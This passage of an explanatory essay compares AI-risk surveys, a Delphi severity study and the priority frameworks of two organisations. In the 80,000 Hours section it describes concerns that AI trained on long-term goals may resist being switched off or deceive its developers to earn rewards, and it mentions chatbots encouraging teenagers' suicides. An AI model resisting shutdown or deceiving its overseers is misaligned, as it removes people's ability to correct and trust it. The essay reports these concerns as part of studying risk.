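| Probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Easier spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 83% substantial or extreme concern |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian control of populations; growing inequality | 69–72% |
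| A powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |
| An AI that causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Harm to public information ranks highest in the concern ratings, and AI that escapes its makers' intentions ranks lowest of the scenarios Portfolio lists. Yet when AI Impacts pooled the three versions of its extinction question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. These answers seem hard to reconcile with the concern ratings. If a researcher's 10% referred entirely to extinction, it would imply an expected 800 million deaths among the about 8 billion people alive, far more than almost anyone expects from deepfakes. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, noted the same apparent contradiction in the 2023 results and wrote that a 10% chance of extinction would cause him extreme concern.

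Part of the explanation is that the questions differ in scope. The concern question covers the next 30 years, while the general extinction question has no deadline, so a researcher who expects disaster in 2090 can give a high probability and a low concern rating. The extinction question also includes every way AI could lead to disaster. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to engineer a virus may count that towards the 10% without worrying much about a machine with bad goals.

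A concern rating also mixes the probability of a harm with its severity, and each participant decides how to combine them. Some may also consider how soon the harm will come or whether anyone could prevent it. Answers to a question about probability alone are easier to interpret, but they don't measure how bad the outcome is. If researchers had ranked all these scenarios by probability alone, false information would probably have come first again, because it is already spreading. The percentages in the table count everyone above a certain level of concern equally, however far above it they are.

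The median rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean answer to the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small group moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. AI Impacts also drew a new set of participants for each round. The change is consistent with growing worry, but it is not evidence that the typical researcher now thinks the danger is twice as large.

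In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety, which was the closest the survey came to asking about priorities. Respondents split almost evenly on the best speed for AI development over the next five years: 34% preferred a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

### One thing that worries you

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They think it treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future and reveals little about how varied or uncertain their views are. Their University College London survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and received 4,260 usable responses, mostly from university researchers.

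For one question, researchers picked from a list of ways AI "could have a negative impact on people's lives". They most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The UK's Office for National Statistics had given the British public the same list in 2023, and the public had the same top three. The fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction among researchers and worse customer service among the public.

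The researchers also answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues read the 3,718 replies and sorted them into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias received 4.5% and existential risk 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues call the last figure a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on "long-term, speculative risks".

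This result helps correct the idea that most AI researchers spend their days worrying about extinction, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction unlikely or unimportant. A question that allows one answer measures what comes to mind first. Many homeowners might name damp as their biggest worry about their house but still insure it against fire. The figures for psychological harm are just as low. Only 2.3% named the loss of skills and critical thinking, and 1.0% the loss of creativity, though some replies about relationships will be among the 5.2% classed as general societal impacts. Few people would conclude from these figures that researchers dismiss those harms.

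Which worry ranks first also depends partly on how the categories are drawn. O'Donovan and colleagues counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these four categories would come to as much as 10.4%, close to the largest single category. The true total may be lower, because one reply could belong to as many as three categories. Other worries can be combined in the same way, and misinformation and manipulation together would reach up to 10.7%.

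Researchers' main worries also partly reflected how far they expected AI capabilities to advance. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

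Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey's questions emphasise extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. Grace replies that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers take existential risk seriously. Both have a point. If a question specifies no mechanism, nobody can tell whether two researchers who answer 10% fear the same event. But we can't learn how likely researchers think extinction is from an open question that never mentions it, and the AI Impacts answers range from 0% to 70%, which shows plenty of the disagreement that O'Donovan and colleagues want to see.

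### The public

Most polls ask the public about extinction on its own, so they don't show how people rank it against other harms. In October 2025, the pollster YouGov asked 1,770 US adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In addition, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports these figures and adds that 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

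A poll for Politico in mid-September 2026 covered 12,407 adults in six countries. Among the Americans, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one and 15% a very small one, while 7% saw no threat. *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, on the Russian site 72news.ru, took these figures from a news agency, so the original English wording may have differed slightly.

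The difference between the 53% in the first poll and the 37% who chose one of the top two answers in the second doesn't show that fear had fallen, because the polls used different wording. "Somewhat likely" suggests a fairly high probability, although people use the phrase loosely. A "significant risk" could be 5%, for example when someone is considering an operation. For the same reason, comparing either poll with the researchers' median of 10% doesn't show that the public is more alarmed.

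Comparisons are more reliable when both groups answer the same question. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked experts and American adults whether AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts said yes, compared with 17% of the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the 1,013 experts in Pew's survey also shared the public's wish for more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap in optimism in their own study, where 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. This comparison is less reliable than Pew's because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later.

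Researchers and the public seem to differ more over how much good AI will do than over which harms to worry about. This difference matters for the politics of AI, but it does not show how either group ranks social harms against extinction.

### How one survey produced two orders

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 AI experts, all of whom had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 400 registered US voters. Each person rated 18 scenarios, which included social harms such as job disruption, discrimination and loss of privacy, as well as terrorist attacks, war between the United States and China, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction.

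Respondents answered two questions about each scenario. They first rated how likely advanced AI was to cause the outcome "in the next decade or two", on a slider from 0% to 100%. They then rated its impact on a 100-point slider with five evenly spaced labels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". For the last scenario, the impact question was "How impactful do you think human extinction might be for society?"

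Both groups rated the existential scenarios as much less likely than the others but much more damaging, as in Sætra and Danaher's risk matrix. Economic and ethical harms such as instability and lost privacy therefore rank above extinction by likelihood and below it by impact. Hoes and Gilardi's American participants saw little difference in impact between existential and other harms, so the change in ranking may depend on which harms a survey describes and how it describes them.

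Multiplying the two answers seems like an obvious way to get a single ranking, but the impact slider makes this harder than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter gives discrimination a 60% likelihood and a "moderate" impact of 50 points, and extinction a 10% likelihood and the full 100 points:

discrimination: 0.6 × 50 = 30

extinction: 0.1 × 100 = 10

Discrimination scores much higher than extinction, but this ranking depends as much on the scale as on the voter. On the slider, extinction can be rated at most twice as bad as a moderate harm, and almost everyone thinks it is worse than that. If the voter thought extinction was 1,000 times as bad, its score would be 0.1 × 50,000, or 5,000, and it would rank first by a wide margin.

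Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that efforts to reduce risk should balance all the classes of harm more carefully, "effectively nullifying the near-vs-long-term debate". Their data don't support such a strong conclusion, because experts and voters broadly agree about which risks are likely and which would be worst, but most of the debate is about how much weight to give likelihood and severity. The survey also described all 18 scenarios as effects of advanced AI "much more capable than current AI technology". Its question on bias therefore concerns discrimination by future systems, and the results provide little evidence of how people rank the discrimination that AI causes today.

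Voters did rate the risks as more likely and more damaging overall than the experts did, and they also considered the existential scenarios more likely. They were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorist attacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist. Given this evidence, though, it is hard to argue that only specialists worry about extinction.

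Changing a few words in a survey question can affect the results as much as asking about impact instead of likelihood. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience in machine learning whether they agreed with nine statements. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously. But campaigners could cite the first result as evidence that experts are worried, or the second as evidence that they are not.

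Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the participants a set of years and asked how likely it was that machines could outperform people at every task by then. They gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked by what year each would be reached. Answers to the first question put the chance at 50% within 34 years, and answers to the second put it at 50% within 17. They assigned the questions at random, so the difference must come mainly from the wording. For anyone who ranks risks by the time left to act, the second estimate leaves half as much time.

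A more recent and much smaller poll shows the same pattern. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. Yet 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. With so few participants, the poll's percentages could easily be off by ten points.

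### Who answers

Most researchers invited to take these surveys do not respond. The table shows how many people each team contacted and how many were included in its results.

| Survey of researchers | Invited | In the results | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 8% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% |
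| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this matches the number of people who started the survey. About 5% finished it, and the analysis excluded some of them.

A low response rate matters only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, but the resulting error can be very large. Roughly 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and about half of those gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. So about 5% of the invited researchers reported that view. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the non-respondents hold the view, to 95%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

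It is hard to guess which way self-selection skewed the results. People who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer a survey on the dangers of AI, but so may people who are tired of hearing about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put "Societal-Scale AI Risks" in the subject line of their email to experts, so the experts could decide whether to take part based on the topic. They offered $50 for ten minutes' work, which should have attracted some people with no strong views, but recruited only 120 experts. They recruited voters with a vaguer advertisement for a survey on "societal issues". They then weighted the voters' answers to match the electorate, which left the voter results about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 140 people.

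Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This suggests little bias on the characteristics they could observe for everyone they invited, but worried researchers may still have answered more often than unworried ones within each group.

Self-selection is a weaker explanation for the reversals within a survey, because each reversal comes from the same group of respondents. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study, the people who rated extinction as unlikely also rated it as extremely damaging. Field's respondents saw all nine statements, and the reversal in Saeri and colleagues' study also comes from a single expert panel. A skewed sample could make a reversal larger or smaller, but it could not easily create one by itself.

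These surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds its participants through published papers, and Portfolio reports that these companies publish less and less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts uses. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents work in universities or research organisations. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, which would make their forecasts valuable. But their salaries and shares depend on those systems, so adding more of them might not make the average answer more accurate.

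## The Delphi study that scored 24 AI risks

In a Delphi study, the same experts answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they see how the others answered and why. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early application of the method in 1963. The experts stay anonymous to one another, so they don't have to contradict a prominent colleague openly. Repeating the questions also helps to clear up misunderstandings. If two experts differ because one misunderstood a definition, reading the comments should bring their answers closer together, so any difference that remains is probably about the risk itself.

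Saeri and colleagues published their Delphi study in June 2026. They put 24 AI risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, on one severity scale, so readers can compare social harms directly with the dangers of more capable systems.

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which were held in September, October and November 2025. Members needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Nine worked at leading AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or the analysis.

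In later rounds, experts saw charts of the earlier ratings, other members' comments and summaries of those comments. An AI model had written at least some of the summaries. Some experts changed their minds. One revised their ratings for competition between AI developers after concluding that serious accidents could often be traced to it. Another kept their ratings for overreliance on AI, writing "I stand by my prior estimates".

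### The 24 risks and the severity scale

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines each risk in a sentence or two. The repository is a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose compilers sorted most of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into these categories:

| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
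| Privacy and security | loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | false information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
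| AI system safety, failures and limitations | misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their field. They did this for two scenarios covering the next five years. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

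Each level has a written description for each of ten kinds of harm. Five cover physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five cover toxic content, differential treatment, privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights. The table shows three of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
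| 1 Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 | noticeable bias at most |
| 2 Minor | serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | clear or systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | widespread or institutionalised discrimination |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | systemic oppression or apartheid-like conditions |
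| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | systemic oppression worldwide |

A risk can reach the top level through any one kind of harm, including intangible damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

One expert's answer on discrimination shows how the scoring works. For business as usual, this person put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe", because biased systems for hiring, credit and healthcare were spreading without adequate safeguards. The mean severity is the average of the level numbers, weighted by those points:

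0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 = 3.3

This is one expert's view, not the panel's. But 3.3 is close to the highest scores in the study, and the expert put the chance of a catastrophe at zero.

### The highest scores

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, and its last column gives the chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

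| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

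The means differ by only 0.05 points, so we can infer almost nothing from the order of these five risks. The list is balanced between the two sides of the argument over present and future harms. Dangerous capabilities and weapons are typical worries of people who follow the growth of AI capabilities, while power centralisation and false information are social harms. Competitive dynamics, a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, could lead to either kind of harm.

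The risks differ more clearly in their estimated chance of catastrophe, which averages about 21% for dangerous capabilities and weapons and 13% for false information. The intervals measure how much these averages might vary with a different group of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a whole may be from the truth.

The rank of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values, depends heavily on the measure used. Experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, clearly above the figure for false information, but its mean severity was too low for the top five. Opinions are unusually divided. Some panel members doubted that AI has goals of its own, while others expected a rapid disaster if something went wrong. Points at both ends of the scale can produce a moderate mean and a high chance of catastrophe.

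With mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). By these estimates, the risks that would remain most dangerous under sensible policy include job losses and environmental damage as well as bioweapons. However, the figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group, of only 34 experts.

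Competitive dynamics dropped out, falling from 17% to 7%. One expert thought that developers could ease competition cheaply, for example by setting up a shared insurance company to police each other. The large fall may reflect such optimism, or it may have happened because a risk that starts high has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the two explanations.

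### Mean severity and expected deaths

Ranking risks by mean severity can give the opposite order from ranking them by expected deaths. For example, two hypothetical risks cause only physical harm. Risk A has a 95% chance of substantial harm (at most 99 casualties) and a 5% chance of negligible harm. Risk B has a 95% chance of negligible harm and a 5% chance of catastrophe (more than 1 million deaths).

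| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 |
| Expected deaths | at most 0.95 × 99 ≈ 94 | at least 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 |

Risk A's mean severity score is more than twice Risk B's, but Risk B would kill at least 500 times as many people on average. Risk B's chance of catastrophe would have to rise from 5% to 47.5% to match Risk A's mean severity, while a chance of about 0.01% would be enough to match Risk A's expected deaths.

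This happens because each step up the scale adds one point, while the harm it describes may grow a hundredfold or more. For financial loss, the first four levels have upper limits of $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. Averaging the level numbers is therefore close to averaging the number of zeros in the damage, which gives rare disasters little weight.

Someone who distrusts all estimates of small probabilities may prefer to rank risks by mean severity, so that a 5% guess doesn't decide the whole ranking. But mean severity differs from expected harm, which is probability multiplied by damage, so the MIT AI Risk Repository's description of the top five as the risks with "the most severe expected harms" could confuse readers.

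Another page on the same site, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View*, sorts the risks by the share given to "catastrophic" unless the visitor selects mean severity. This default would put Risk B above Risk A. The page misleadingly describes the figure as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". Experts spread their points over all five levels, so a result of 21.5% is the average probability they gave to a catastrophe, not the share of experts who expect one.

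Ranking risks by the chance of catastrophe also has a weakness, because the top severity level has no upper limit. A 5% chance of 2 million deaths counts the same as a 5% chance of human extinction, although the expected deaths are 100,000 in the first case and, with about 8 billion people alive, 400 million in the second. Neither measure can therefore show how extinction compares with smaller catastrophes, even though much of the public argument is about extinction.

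### Catastrophe without deaths

A risk can reach the top level, "catastrophe", through financial damage alone. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. At least one expert read the new threshold as a five-year total, or $20 billion a year, and wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceeded that rate. On that reading, cybercrime would count as a catastrophe if it continued at its current level for five years.

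An average can hide such differences in interpretation. Suppose 15 experts out of 100 put all their points on "catastrophic" because they think the losses are already that large, and the other 85 give it 7%. The average would be 21%, the same as the panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks, though none of the 100 gave an answer close to it.

The scale counts losses without subtracting gains. One expert pointed out that if 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the scale would count this as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. The same expert asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the scale has no level for that range.

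The severity of discrimination depends partly on whether experts think of it as unequal treatment or as lost money. Biased hiring software across a whole country would probably count as level 3 in the column for differential treatment, where only worldwide systemic oppression is catastrophic. An expert who counts the victims' lost wages instead could place the same software higher. One expert expected unintentional bias in recruitment, insurance and loans to cost more than $2 billion a year, which the scale would class as severe.

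### Why overreliance ranks higher as a concern

Overreliance ranked 20th for severity but 8th among the experts' top concerns, probably partly because none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale is named for mental health or relationships. The overreliance category includes emotional dependence on AI, inappropriate relationships with it and weaker social ties, as well as practical dangers such as trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency.

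Saeri and colleagues write that they wanted a scale that could apply to psychological harm. Experts could record some of that harm under other headings, such as a suicide as a death or harassment as toxic content. But if 5 million people became lonelier and less able to make their own decisions, the scale would have no obvious place for that harm unless it also led to injuries, financial losses or violations of rights.

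The experts' comments show how they worked around this. One, rating overreliance, cited lawyers who submitted briefs with AI-invented content, which could cost $10,000 in a single case. Another, rating loss of human agency, counted suicides linked to emotional reliance on AI. A third, rating competitive dynamics, cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, because competition may push companies to keep users talking. Some of the most serious psychological harm may therefore have raised the scores of other risks.

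The scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings did not mean it was unimportant. The study was less cautious about overreliance, which deserves at least part of the same warning because the scale covered the medical errors and financial costs it can cause, but not the loss of a friendship.

When asked about their top concerns, experts could choose a risk for any reason. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

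Some experts explained their choices with criteria that the severity scale barely includes. One chose overreliance because it develops silently and becomes extremely hard to reverse once institutions depend on it, and left out risks, such as privacy breaches, that they expected governments and companies to reduce anyway. Another chose loss of human agency partly because they thought it would be highly neglected while there was still time to avoid the worst outcomes. These are sensible reasons to prioritize a risk, and a person who uses them can put overreliance near the top and still agree that other risks would do more damage by 2030.

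The gap between 20th and 8th place may also look larger than it is. The panel's severity scores cluster around "substantial", so a small difference in score could move a risk several places. On the list of concerns, a risk needed support from at most about a fifth of the experts to place eighth.

### Categories that overlap

Two of the top five risks are hard to tell apart. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers people who use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories. Fear of a single event can therefore raise both scores.

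Other categories are mainly causes of harm. A race between developers hurts people when it leads to an unsafe product, and weak regulation hurts them when it fails to prevent some other harm. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it directly causes other harms, including those from autonomous weapons. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the same deaths can be counted under both a cause and its effect. A high score for governance failure is useful to a government deciding what to fix, but confusing if the government wants to know which harm will be largest.

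The overlap also makes it a mistake to combine the percentages. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the outcomes are probably correlated. One huge cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, security vulnerabilities and governance failure at once.

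When people choose their top concerns, dividing a subject into several categories can make each one look less important than a single combined category would. The study covers the misuse and spread of untrue information in three categories: false information, loss of consensus reality, and disinformation and influence. Experts who worry about the whole subject may split their choices among the three.

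### Experts who rated their own fields

Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, depending on how many claimed relevant knowledge. This helps exclude uninformed ratings, since a specialist in biological weapons may know little about hiring software. But people often study a danger because they already think it is serious, so they may overrate it. The order of the risks would stay the same if every group of specialists exaggerated equally, but it could change if, for example, weapons specialists exaggerated more than discrimination specialists did.

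Everyone answered the question about top concerns for all the risks, so it partly checks whether specialists' attachment to their own fields raised the scores. Weapons, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities also come near the top on this question, so that attachment is unlikely to explain their high scores completely. The question cannot correct for who joined the panel. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

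Several rounds of discussion cannot remove a bias that most of the panel shares. After these rounds, the experts also still disagreed sharply about severity, particularly about how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about cybercrime.

The study only partly addresses who bears the harm. Experts rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Because these groups are defined by their roles in the AI industry and its regulation, a rich investor and a migrant at an automated border control could both be "affected stakeholders". The ratings therefore don't show which risks fall on people who are already badly off.

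Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, similarly describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The two frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite come from American agencies that manage dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study similar ones that failed, whereas the AI figures average experts' beliefs about mostly unprecedented events. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a convenient reference level and note that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The risks may well deserve much more effort, but the comparison with dams makes the case look more precise than it is. The study also did not measure how tractable each risk is, so it cannot show which one that effort would reduce most.

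### Lower estimates from forecasting tournaments

Participants in a forecasting tournament estimate the probability of future events, often after trying to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues report that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. They also report estimates from earlier tournaments of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

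Some of the difference comes from the threshold, which was 800 million deaths in one tournament and 1 million in the Delphi study. If one in 60 events bad enough for the Delphi study's top level also killed 800 million people, a 21.5% chance of the smaller catastrophe would fit with a 0.35% chance of the larger one. That proportion is believable, especially if many of the smaller catastrophes are financial and kill few people. A 0.01% chance of the larger catastrophe would require a proportion of about one in 2,000.

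The choice of participants probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) do, and that their own panel may be less well calibrated. This is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages. But a strong record on elections or oil prices may not carry over to a technology that has never caused a comparable disaster, so the superforecasters' lower figures are not necessarily better.

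Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". The forecast they cite comes from a Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That threshold is far lower for deaths than the Delphi study's and twice as high for money. A fair test would be to ask the Delphi panel and experienced forecasters the same question.

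A panel could overestimate the probability of every risk tenfold and still rank the risks correctly. That error would matter most to someone who has to divide money between AI and other dangers, such as pandemics. Someone dividing a fixed AI budget between bias and biological weapons relies more on the ranking, which cannot be checked against estimates of the danger from AI as a whole.

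## 80,000 Hours and AlgorithmWatch on how to set priorities

Tractability, which the Delphi study left out, is central to how 80,000 Hours sets its priorities. The charity, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, has ranked risks from AI first since 2016. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group based in Berlin and Zurich, also takes long-term risks seriously, but it works on discrimination, election misinformation and the working conditions of people who train AI.

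### What each organisation puts first

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* places loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics almost tied at the top. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank below them. Discrimination by AI and dependence on chatbots are not among these eight.

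80,000 Hours worries about loss of control because companies are training AI to pursue long-term goals. A system is more likely to reach almost any goal if nobody switches it off, so this training may also teach it to protect itself. Developers can reward answers that look honest, but a system that has learned to deceive them may earn the same reward. Concentrated power is a separate worry, because it could arise even if AI obeyed its owners perfectly. A dictator today needs the loyalty of many soldiers, but might not need anyone's if AI ran the army. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours added this problem near the top of its list and said it might deserve new recruits even more than AI takeover does, because so few people worked on it.

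80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* mentions present harms, including chatbots that encouraged emotionally dependent teenagers to kill themselves, racist and sexist outputs, scams, and the unpaid use of artists' work. The charity says that lots of people should work on these dangers, but that work on longer-term risks needs to grow. It adds that some research serves both purposes, since methods for making a model do what its developers want could also stop it from discriminating.

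AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), explains the group's choices without ranking them. It describes tools for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, and investigations of data centres, working conditions and algorithmic discrimination. The group also studied chatbots' safeguards against misinformation before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates.

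Loi and colleagues reject AGI as the sole focus for two main reasons. They think this focus draws attention away from powerful systems that already need rules. They also object that many people treat AGI as inevitable, so the public debates how to make it safe instead of deciding which systems ought to be built. The second objection fits some of their targets, such as Sam Altman, better than 80,000 Hours, which calls AGI within a decade plausible but "far from guaranteed".

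The two organisations also choose between different options. 80,000 Hours compares AI with problems such as malaria and factory farming, while AlgorithmWatch has already decided to work on AI and chooses which of its effects to focus on.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

A donor would like to know how much good one more dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three factors. The charity developed this method from one created by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Written out, the factors are:

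good done ÷ extra dollars = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

"Share of problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel and the two sides are equal.

The first factor is scale, or how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Next comes solvability, another name for tractability, which the charity measures as the fraction of the problem that a doubling of direct effort would solve. The last is neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases a $10 million budget by 10% but a $100 million budget by only 1%, so it counts for more where little money is already being spent. For a small donation, the formula becomes:

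extra good ≈ scale × fraction solved by doubling × (donation ÷ current budget)

Consider two invented problems. Problem A is happening now, and solving it would be worth 100 units of good. It has a budget of $100 million, and doubling that would solve 10% of it. Problem B would be worth 10,000 units but has only a 1% chance of arising. It has a budget of $10 million, and doubling that would solve 2% of it. An extra $1 million would achieve:

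A: 100 × 0.10 × (1 ÷ 100) = 0.1 units

B: 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.02 × (1 ÷ 10) = 0.2 units

So the donor should choose B. But if B has a 0.1% chance of arising, the same money spent on B yields 0.02 units, and A is five times better. The two are equal if that chance is 0.5%.

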